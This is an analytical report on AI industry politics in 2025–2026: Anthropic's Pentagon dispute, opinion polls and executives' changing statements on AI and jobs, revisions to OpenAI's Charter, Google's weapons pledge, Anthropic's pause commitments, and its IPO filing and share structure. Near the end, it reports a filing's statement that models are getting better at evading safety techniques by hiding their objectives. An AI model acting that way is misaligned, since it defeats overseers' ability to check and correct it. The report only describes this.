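But SB 53's main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares start-ups. The large competitors it covers could easily afford to comply, so the law would be a weak way for Anthropic to hurt its rivals.

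Anthropic's advocacy was not very expensive either, since $20 million is about six hours of revenue at the $30 billion annual rate it later reported. The greater risk was political, because the company was opposing the White House on state laws.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did the company much more harm. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that threatens a company's business with the military and its contractors. A company that cared only about revenue and access would probably have given way, because the assurances had no obvious commercial value. Anthropic's stand may have impressed some customers and recruits, but the company could not have counted on that to make up for the loss.

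Anthropic was willing to work with the armed forces, and in its 2025 submission it had asked the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to use all their existing powers to buy and develop AI faster. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic cared about two particular limits, but weaker evidence about its motives for supporting state regulation.

Anthropic also accommodated the government. It told the administration that it wanted to strengthen American "dominance", praised Trump's energy policy and applauded parts of the finished plan. After the Pentagon dispute began, it hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with strong ties to Trump. Anthropic gave up little by taking these steps, and they might have helped to repair the relationship. They do not negate its refusal, because a company can hire well-connected lobbyists to defend an unpopular position as well as to abandon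 one.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Other developers that update their models have much the same ability, so the reasoning could also apply to them. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

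### A safe answer in China

American companies that wanted favours from Washington all promised American leadership, but their published requests on chips, testing and state laws conflicted, and one company sued the government. Chinese developers have far less room to disagree with their government. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI and Yan Junjie of MiniMax have all said publicly that they are working towards AGI. Yet when Western visitors asked Chinese AI researchers in person what future they wanted, one after another gave the same modest answer, that they hoped AI would replace them. Founders of robotics companies said they hoped robots would relieve a shortage of workers.

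The visitors took this as caution. It was safest to tell foreigners, who might write down anything they heard, about a future in which the speaker was no longer needed and the technology served the state's plans. Some of the researchers may have meant it, but their answers were so similar that the visitors couldn't tell which ones.

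## Public hostility and the new message on jobs, 2026

By early 2026 more Americans disliked AI than liked it, and most expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Over the next few months several executives who had forecast heavy job losses began saying that AI would make workers more productive and leave them plenty to do.

### What the polls asked

NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. Blue Rose Research tests political messages for Democrats. Its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* draws on several of the firm's online surveys, including one of 6,594 people on 11 March.

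| Pollster | Question | Favourable | In between | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Feelings toward "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence" | 26% positive | 27% neutral | 46% negative |
| NBC News | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks, or the reverse? | 34% benefits | 2% a little of both | 57% risks |
| Pew Research Center | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 9% more excited than concerned | 37% equally | 52% more concerned than excited |
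| Blue Rose Research | Optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society? | 18% optimistic | 29% not sure | 39% pessimistic |
| Blue Rose Research | Optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of AI? | 44% optimistic | Not given | 41% pessimistic |

Much of the variation comes from people with mixed feelings. NBC's first question let them answer "neutral". Its question about risks and benefits pushed them to choose a side, and both shares were higher, the negative by 11 points and the positive by eight. The two Blue Rose results are compatible, because someone can expect AI itself to develop well and still expect society to suffer from it.

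Napolitan News Service (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters on 9 and 10 March and found that 43% thought it riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation, while 33% thought it riskier to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Even when the question mentioned a foreign rival, more voters worried about the companies than about strict rules, but the margin was narrower than in NBC's question about risks and benefits.

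Wording affected the answers about jobs too. In the March survey by Blue Rose Research, 56% worried that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% worried about losing a job within a year for any reason. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the first figure should not be higher. Mentioning AI seems to have made people more anxious. Worries about other people were more common, with 79% concerned about young people finding fewer jobs because of AI and the same share concerned about the government having no plan to protect workers.

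Pew has asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI since 2021, which makes its surveys the best guide to when opinion changed. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. The share of all adults who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

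These numbers are not evidence that AI was deciding many votes. Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue over the past year.

The surveys also gave companies a reason to talk about work instead of welfare. When Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from AI job losses, 54% wanted it to ensure that there were new jobs, and only 17% wanted it to pay people directly, as in Altman's old idea of a dividend for every adult. But 67% distrusted leaders who said that AI would not cause widespread job losses, and only 26% trusted them.

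### From warnings to reassurance

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He urged companies and politicians to stop "sugarcoating" the risk (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why*, 2026).

Altman had made alarming forecasts too, though he usually added that people would find new things to do. *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen* (Schneid, 2026) quotes his prediction that entire categories of jobs would be "totally, totally gone". On 11 March 2026, Altman told an infrastructure conference that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment" and that in many jobs it would be hard to "outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI. According to Lichtenberg, he also complained that almost every company making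 layoffs blamed AI, whether or not it was the reason.

Early on Friday 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. The authorities charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Two days later there was gunfire at or near the house. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counted this as a second attack, but OpenAI told Platformer that it was unrelated.

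Hours after the firebombing, Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it would deter the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He had journalists in mind as well as activists. The New Yorker had just published a long investigation of his conduct, and NonZero Newsletter noted that Altman called the article "incendiary" and that he suggested the attack might show the power of words and narratives.

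The following week Lehane told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He criticised both doomers and extreme optimists, as he did in his advice to candidates, and wanted the industry to explain why AI would be good for families (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better*).

The suspect's manifesto, though, warned of human extinction. In a separate shooting that month, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre and left a note about data centres. Neither incident was obviously about jobs. If the violence alone had prompted the new message, we would expect OpenAI to have focused on extinction and electricity bills.

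OpenAI also had a competitive reason to attack gloomy forecasts. In the days after Altman's appeal for calm, Denise Dresser sent staff her memo attacking Anthropic. "Their story is built on fear," she wrote, predicting that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time". She also accused Anthropic of overstating its annualised revenue by $8 billion. Platformer explained that the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently and that accounting rules allow both methods. Anthropic had most recently reported annualised revenue of $30 billion, and OpenAI $25 billion. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said its leaders should stop caricaturing their rival.

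Dresser, the head of sales, wrote the memo for staff, not the public. She may have believed the hopeful account of AI, but she also described it as a competitive advantage in winning customers.

Around the beginning of May, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people, not build "entities to replace them". Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* reported that he called "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long term. On 26 May he went further, telling the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in an interview that OpenAI's leaders had been roughly right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs would be gone by then. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reported that he did not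 expect the sort of apocalypse that "some of the companies in our space advocate or talk about". Anthropic had warned of heavy job losses but had not advocated them.

Altman retracted less than the headlines suggested. He had been wrong about the pace so far, but he said the danger "still may" happen. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* reported that he still expected most customer support jobs to disappear. He gave no figures for the losses he had expected, so nobody can tell how wrong he had been. His promise to augment people is a statement of intent, which employment data cannot confirm or refute. It also fits awkwardly with the Charter's definition of AGI, because a system that outperforms people at most paid work can help employees only if employers keep them on.

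Anthropic's message on jobs was mixed. On 5 May, three weeks before Altman's interview, Amodei sat beside Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase at Anthropic's press briefing on financial services and offered a much gentler theory. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that part expands to fill the working day. He immediately added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "this big disruption" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*).

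Later that month Chris Olah, another Anthropic co-founder, told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* set his remark beside Altman's interview from the same week.

In June Amodei sounded gloomier again, writing in a policy essay that large and lasting job losses might be intrinsic to AI. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) summarizes his remedies in Chinese. He proposed insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax breaks for employers who keep staff, and subsidies for training. If demand for human work fell permanently, he would tax AI companies or capital gains to pay for a basic income.

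In late June, Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* described a general softening in tone among executives, including Amodei. That fit his remarks in May, but not the essay. In November, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* (2026) reported that a member of Anthropic's safeguards staff thought almost everyone could become permanently unemployable, with superhuman AI arriving by the end of 2027. A day later, Puri's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) reported Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs as news.

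### The economic case for more work

Altman, Amodei and their allies relied on three arguments, and economists had developed all of them before the executives took them up.

**New tasks.** The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish two effects of automation. Machines take over some tasks people used to do, and innovation creates new tasks that people do better. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains that total demand for labour depends on which effect is larger, and on how much more people buy as production gets cheaper. History is encouraging. Smith quotes the economist Alex Imas as saying that about six in ten of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expects AI-written software to create work in security and compliance, because companies will have far more software to protect.

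In the nineteenth century, William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Executives now apply this "Jevons paradox" to work, arguing that if AI makes lawyers more productive, legal advice will become cheaper and more people will buy it.

Whether jobs survive depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI lets one lawyer do the work of ten, and the price of advice falls to a tenth. If a town with 100 lawyers then buys three times as much advice, it needs only 30 of them. If it buys ten times as much, it needs all 100, and if it buys 20 times as much, it needs 200. Amodei's remark about the remaining 10% filling the working day therefore assumes that customers want about ten times as much of what the worker produces. That is plausible for software, which most businesses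 would use in more places if it were cheaper, but much less so for tax returns.

*Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the economist Torsten Slok cites call centre work as a vulnerable occupation where employment has held steady or grown. Altman, however, expects most customer support jobs to vanish. Early employment figures can mislead. Cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers at first, but the number of tellers fell sharply over the following two decades.

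Altman said he let an AI answer his messages, with its replies labelled as coming from "Sam's AI", then went back to answering some himself because people care about dealing with people. Imas argues more generally that the jobs that last will be those where the human is the product, such as nursing, teaching, live performance and childcare.

Altman's experiment is weak evidence about most workers. People who write to the head of OpenAI want an answer from him in particular, while someone renewing an insurance policy may not care who handles it. Smith also doubts the argument, because he has seen people pay extra for a driverless Waymo to avoid talking to a driver. He suspects that children who grow up with AI tutors and companions will care less about human contact.

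All three arguments weaken if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at everything. It could then do the new tasks too, an objection Mowshowitz made to Altman's essay in 2025. It could also do the last 10% of a job. If the human part shrank to 1%, customers would have to buy a hundred times as much to keep everyone employed, and if it shrank to nothing, no increase in demand would save the jobs. Jobs in human service would last longest, because customers are partly paying for a human, but displaced workers would crowd into them and push down wages.

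Economists also point to comparative advantage. Even if AI does everything better, computing power is limited, so its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other work to people. Smith accepts this but notes that it protects workers less as data centres multiply and compete with people for land and energy. Where customers do not mind who does the work, a person cannot charge more than the machine. If an AI system can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $30, the bookkeeper can still earn $30 for it. If the AI's price falls to $1, the bookkeeper may still find work but could not live on the pay.

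So the executives' argument is strong for the next few years, when AI will still do some parts of most jobs badly, but weak for the period after superintelligence, which they also say they are building. Altman did not say which period he meant.

### Employment by late 2026

Official statistics showed little sign of a crisis. American employers added 178,000 jobs in March 2026 and unemployment was 4.3%, Angelo reported. In June unemployment was 4.2%, and there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no significant change since ChatGPT's release in the mix of occupations or in how long people from the jobs most exposed to AI stayed unemployed.

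Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion in July. He compared workers in jobs with many tasks that customers automate with Claude to workers in jobs with few. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, unemployment should have risen faster in the first group, but it had not. He also pointed out that there was no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which Claude could handle every task. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," he wrote, at least not because of AI.

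McCrory's findings are more credible because they were inconvenient for his employer's chief executive, although they also helped the company, whose products many people feared. He did find one worrying sign: employers had slowed their hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs over the past year. Researchers at Stanford had found the same. This slowdown may not show up in unemployment rates, because a firm can stop recruiting graduates without dismissing anyone, and a graduate who takes a café job counts as employed.

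Layoffs are harder to interpret. Technology companies cut more than 115,000 jobs in the first five months of 2026, nearly as many as the 124,000 they cut in all of 2025, and Meta, Amazon and Snap were among those mentioning AI (Rogelberg, 2026). But a company that has hired too many people, or needs money for data centres, may prefer to say that AI has made it efficient. Altman called this "AI washing" in February, though he added that some of the displacement was real (Rogelberg, 2026). Meanwhile, job advertisements for software engineers on Indeed rose by 18% in a year, while all advertisements fell by 4.3%, Axios reported. AI has changed programming more than any other work, so this is some of the best evidence for growing demand.

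This evidence counts against the early end of Amodei's time range, but it doesn't refute his forecast, which runs until May 2030. For unemployment to reach even 10% by then, it would have to rise by about an eighth of a percentage point every month from June 2026, and it had barely moved in the forecast's first year. Most of these figures date from the summer or earlier, before the strongest models of late 2026.

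### Why the message changed

Altman himself explained the change by pointing to mild employment data, and what he said about the past was true. But the data hardly changed between March, when he predicted a painful adjustment, and late May, when he was delighted to have been wrong. He could reply that each month without much disruption counts for more as the models improve, and he did say in March that AI had only recently become useful across much of the economy. Even so, Olah had access to the same statistics and gave a warning that same week that was nearly the opposite of Altman's view. The past year's data were consistent with both men's expectations for the next decade.

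Public anger fits the timing better. At the March conference Altman acknowledged that AI had a public relations problem, which pollsters had already measured. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Schneid that the industry had reversed itself in response to negative opinion, but that it was hard to say whether its forecasts had changed or only its narrative. Opponents were already using the job-loss forecasts against the industry. One advertisement that Blue Rose Research tested began by claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promised to make the companies pay. In Blue Rose's experiments, videos with this kind of message raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

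The approaching share sales explain the new message on jobs less well than they first appear to. Reuters reported in May that OpenAI was about to file confidentially for a sale that could value it at $1 trillion. Investors might worry about angry voters and new taxes, but they might also pay more for a company that could capture much of what the world spends on wages. A promise to keep workers in their jobs makes that market look smaller. Amodei's conduct also fits this explanation poorly, because he returned to warning of permanent job losses and proposed taxing companies like his own while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

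Customers had begun to complain about costs, and these complaints may have mattered more. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, and a vice president at Nvidia said his team's computing cost far more than its employees. If AI costs more than staff, companies cannot easily sell it as a cheap replacement for them, though they can still sell it as a way to help staff produce more.

OpenAI also gained from the contrast with Anthropic. Within about six weeks, Lehane, Dresser and Altman all presented OpenAI as the hopeful company, speaking to the press, to staff and to a banker, and two of them criticized companies with a darker message. We would expect this consistency from a company positioning itself against a rival that had overtaken it in reported revenue. Such positioning doesn't explain why Amodei softened his own message in May.

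The difference in Amodei's emphasis may have more to do with the occasion. He emphasised growing productivity at a press briefing about financial services, with the head of a bank beside him, but lasting unemployment in an essay about policy. He did say at the briefing that disruption was possible, and the two messages are compatible if AI first makes workers more productive and later replaces them. OpenAI's change looks more like a response to voters and to Anthropic, made easier by employment figures that Altman could truthfully cite in support.

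### Who made the public afraid

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, found Altman's call for calm unconvincing. He condemned the attacks but pointed out that executives had spent a decade describing AI in terms of extinction, demons and the Manhattan Project, and that Altman's own post called it perhaps the largest change to society ever. The public's dislike of AI "was not invented by journalists", he wrote, and the people building the systems had helped to create it. If they still believed their forecasts, he could not see what lowering the temperature would mean. He thought they should accept democratic oversight instead of lobbying against it.

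Pew's figures support part of this. Concern jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, when Altman testified about the dangers and the heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement. Millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time in those months, so the product may have worried them more than the warnings did. After that, overall concern stayed flat through Amodei's starkest warnings about jobs. Fear of unemployment did rise, and his warnings may have added to it, but so may the weaker hiring of young people and the layoffs that companies blamed on AI.

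Smith explains why giving a warning can make someone unpopular. Amodei thinks AI progress is inevitable, so he believes he is helping people prepare. Most people think society can choose whether to build AI, so they hear the head of an AI company threatening to put them out of work. Smith considers the new message much better politics than the old one, which he summarised as a promise to put people on welfare forever and perhaps wipe out the species. He doubts that everyone repeating the new message believes it.

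Smith hopes that researchers might come to think of AI as a tool for people rather than a substitute for them. They might then choose different projects and build products that give workers new abilities. He does not think governments could force this, because nobody can dictate a technology's economic value before it exists, but he thinks a change of attitude inside the laboratories might bring it about.

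The AI laboratories' customers will also affect what happens to jobs. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to help businesses find new revenue, not just cut their wage bills. But businesses can use the same model for either purpose. At the May briefing, he had said that companies could do more with the staff they had, "but that requires creativity", or do the same with fewer people.

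## What became of the founding commitments, 2019 to 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published about two weeks after the attack on Altman's home, lists five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. OpenAI had made quite different promises in its 2018 Charter. It was then a nonprofit without shareholders, and Elon Musk thought it had no chance of keeping up with Google. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth roughly $800 billion (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*).

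### The Charter and the 2026 principles

| | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AGI | 12 | 2, in a text more than twice as long |
| If a safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first | Stop competing with it and start assisting it | No such promise |
| Duty to humanity | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | The mission is still to benefit all of humanity, but there is no fiduciary duty |
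| Safety | Do the research needed to make AGI safe and get other developers to use it | Build safe systems, help society defend itself against new pathogens and cyberattacks, and relax limits as evidence accumulates |
| Power | Avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist concentration, and leave key decisions to democratic processes as well as AI companies |
| Cooperation | Work with other institutions and publish most research, though less over time | Expect periods of working with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further |
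| Changing the principles | The Charter will guide OpenAI "throughout" the development of AGI | OpenAI must be ready to change its positions and will be open about when, how and why |

The fall in mentions of AGI is weak evidence for Desmarais's conclusion that OpenAI cared less about it. Altman had been complaining that the term was badly defined, and in the principles he wrote about "superintelligence" and "truly general AI" instead.

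The missing stop-and-assist clause matters more. By spring 2026 OpenAI was valuable enough that keeping the promise would have been costly, and Anthropic had arguably pulled ahead, since it was reporting more revenue. Revenue doesn't show which company is closest to AGI, but a board that took the clause seriously would have had to ask whether Anthropic met its conditions.

Altman could have made three arguments for dropping the clause, but he used none of them to explain its removal. He had said in December 2025 that OpenAI had, in a sense, already built AGI, in which case no rival could build it first. The clause also describes one project in the lead, while by 2026 several companies were close together. Finally, following the clause might concentrate power, because if OpenAI put its staff and computers behind Anthropic, fewer people would be in charge of the technology. Altman had just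 written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that nobody should have the ring.

The closest thing to a replacement for the Charter's clause is Altman's statement that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This covers more situations than the old clause, because OpenAI might stop for a danger even when no rival was ahead. But Altman says only that he expects such periods, and he doesn't say what would trigger one. The Charter gave an example of a trigger, which was a rival having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

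OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter. It was still on the company's website on 24 June 2026, two months after the new principles appeared, with no notice that anything had replaced it. Altman never mentions the Charter in the principles, so readers can't tell which document governs where the two differ. The principles are probably the better guide to what OpenAI intends, because they are newer and the chief executive put his name to them.

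Altman gives only general reasons for revising OpenAI's positions. He wrote that the future is very unpredictable, that OpenAI has to update its views as it learns, and that it is a much larger force in the world than before. His one example of a past mistake is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. He calls that worry misplaced and says it led OpenAI to discover gradual release. This is a fair example of learning from experience, but it has no bearing on the commitment to help a rival, which was OpenAI's most demanding. Altman left that commitment out without saying so, in the same text in which he promised to be transparent about changes to OpenAI's principles.

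heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) suggested that the passages against concentrated power might be a response to political pressure and looming regulation. It also mentioned QuitGPT, a boycott campaign over OpenAI's ties to American politics. OpenAI had signed a deal with the Pentagon on 28 February, after Anthropic refused the government's terms, and some users had moved to Claude.

Altman also used the principles to defend what OpenAI was already doing. He admitted that it "looks weird" to buy huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue, and attributed the purchases to a belief in universal prosperity. In the Charter, OpenAI had mostly listed things it might one day have to give up, whereas under the new principles it should win more users and build more data centres. However, Altman also said that AI companies should not make the key decisions alone, which could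 eventually require OpenAI to give something up.

OpenAI had already shortened the mission statement in its tax filings. In the filing for 2024, it replaced several sentences with one, giving its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) focused mainly on the removal of the word "safely". The removal looks less dramatic because the sentence defining the mission in OpenAI's Charter doesn't contain the word either. But in the Charter, OpenAI immediately went on to promise "safe and beneficial AGI" and gave safety its own section.

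### Who owns OpenAI

OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave a safety reason for capping investors' returns, which was that without a cap the company might be tempted to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous. In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would replace the capped stakes with ordinary shares. He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies.

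This is a reasonable answer to the worry that one company would end up with most of the world's wealth. It doesn't answer OpenAI's own 2023 argument, because a company with many competitors has more reason to release a dangerous system early, and uncapped shares increase the reward for doing so.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic already had. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. It also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

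Whether the nonprofit gained from the change depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps entitled investors and staff to the first $1 trillion of OpenAI's value and the nonprofit to everything above it. If OpenAI ended up worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but would hold $130 billion under the new terms. If OpenAI ended up worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps but would hold $2.6 trillion under the new terms, plus anything the warrant added. The two arrangements break even at about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI designed the cap for the case in which AGI made one company extremely rich, and in that case the nonprofit would now receive much less.

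The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that, on safety and security, the directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The attorneys general can therefore enforce part of the duty to humanity that OpenAI declared in 2018, which no member of the public could enforce. But nearly the same people sat on the Foundation's and the corporation's boards when the new structure began, so the Foundation was largely overseeing itself. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, described OpenAI as "technically under the control of a nonprofit".

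Musk had asked a federal court to remove Altman and undo the conversion. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public but did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises to early donors.

### Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause

Google made its best-known promise in 2018 under pressure from thousands of employees who protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" to people, as well as surveillance that violates international norms.

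Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration. It promised instead to use "appropriate human oversight" and to respect "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The new promise allows weapons that Google considers lawful, so an outsider can no longer check whether Google is keeping its promise just by asking whether it is building weapons.

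Demis Hassabis co-wrote the announcement with James Manyika, a Google executive. Hassabis and his co-founders had reportedly sold DeepMind to Google on condition that it ban military uses. The announcement argued that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Many people with no financial stake in Google agreed, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine. But the argument was just as strong in 2022 and 2023, when Google kept the ban, so the timing fits the change of government better than it fits world events.

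Anthropic's equivalent was its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly.

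In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own models would then add little to the danger. In February 2026 it gave up the general promise to pause and said it would delay a dangerous model only while it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

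The argument is serious, because a pause by one company gains little time if four others keep going. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise, and had hoped its policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar limits. Several companies published safety frameworks, but no government required a pause. Under the new wording, Anthropic is least bound when competition is closest, which is also when it would be most tempted to compromise on safety. It did at least publish its reasons with the change.

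In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found much the same position in the document Anthropic prepared for investors that October. He concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

### A vision written under legal liability

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November and sold 980 million of them, almost all newly issued. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and broke the $75 billion record that Musk's SpaceX had set in June. Before the sale, Anthropic had to describe itself in a registration statement, or S-1, and could be liable for false or misleading statements in it.

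Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "long-term benefit". The 2021 version referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and Anthropic adopted nearly the present wording soon afterwards (Willison, 2026). Its mission has therefore changed less than OpenAI's. It is also vaguer than OpenAI's Charter, with no definition of AGI and no promise to a rival, so Anthropic has had fewer commitments to retract.

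Most of the dangers in Dario Amodei's January essay reappear in the risk factors of Anthropic's S-1, which fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists models that act harmfully on their own, cyberattacks, biological misuse, surveillance states, and wealth and power concentrated in a few hands. Nolan thought these might be the wildest disclosures ever from a company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", because it mentions extinction only briefly and treats misaligned AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Both can be right, since Nolan compared Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz with its own earlier statements.

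Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Anthropic warns in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a statement that would be true for almost any probability.

Some narrower admissions are better evidence of what Anthropic believes, because they describe what is already happening and give investors a reason not to buy. Anthropic told investors that its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research. It also said the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result".

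The filing differs most from the essays on recursive self-improvement. Amodei's January essay warned that AI might be able to build its own successor within one or two years. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is now to "close the loop" in this way, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The two statements are compatible, but the public read about a danger to prepare for, while investors read about an advantage Anthropic had to secure. The two documents, published nine months apart, are some of the clearest evidence that Anthropic tailors its message to its audience.

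Nobody can make the same comparison for OpenAI yet. It filed confidentially to go public on 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic announced its own plans, and said the offering might take a while because some things were easier to do as a private company. In September Altman ruled out going public that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" and saying OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

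OpenAI may also have delayed its IPO for financial reasons. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI had hoped in September to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by 1 December it had cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it expected. Altman may not have known this when he gave his explanation. Whatever the reason, the delay means OpenAI does not yet have to tell investors, under threat of a lawsuit, how dangerous it thinks its products are.

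### The trust and the founders' vote

People who bought Anthropic's shares in November got very little say in running it, because their votes can never exceed 49.9% of the total. The other 50.1% belongs to a special share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this share pays nothing and that issuing new stock cannot dilute it. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders.

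Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Together they own about a tenth of Anthropic. If each keeps a pledge to give away 80%, they will have about $4 billion apiece and fewer ordinary votes, but their special share will still carry 50.1% of the total. The pledge is a costly signal that they don't mainly want money, but it doesn't show whether they want control, because they designed the structure so that they would keep their majority even after giving away their wealth.

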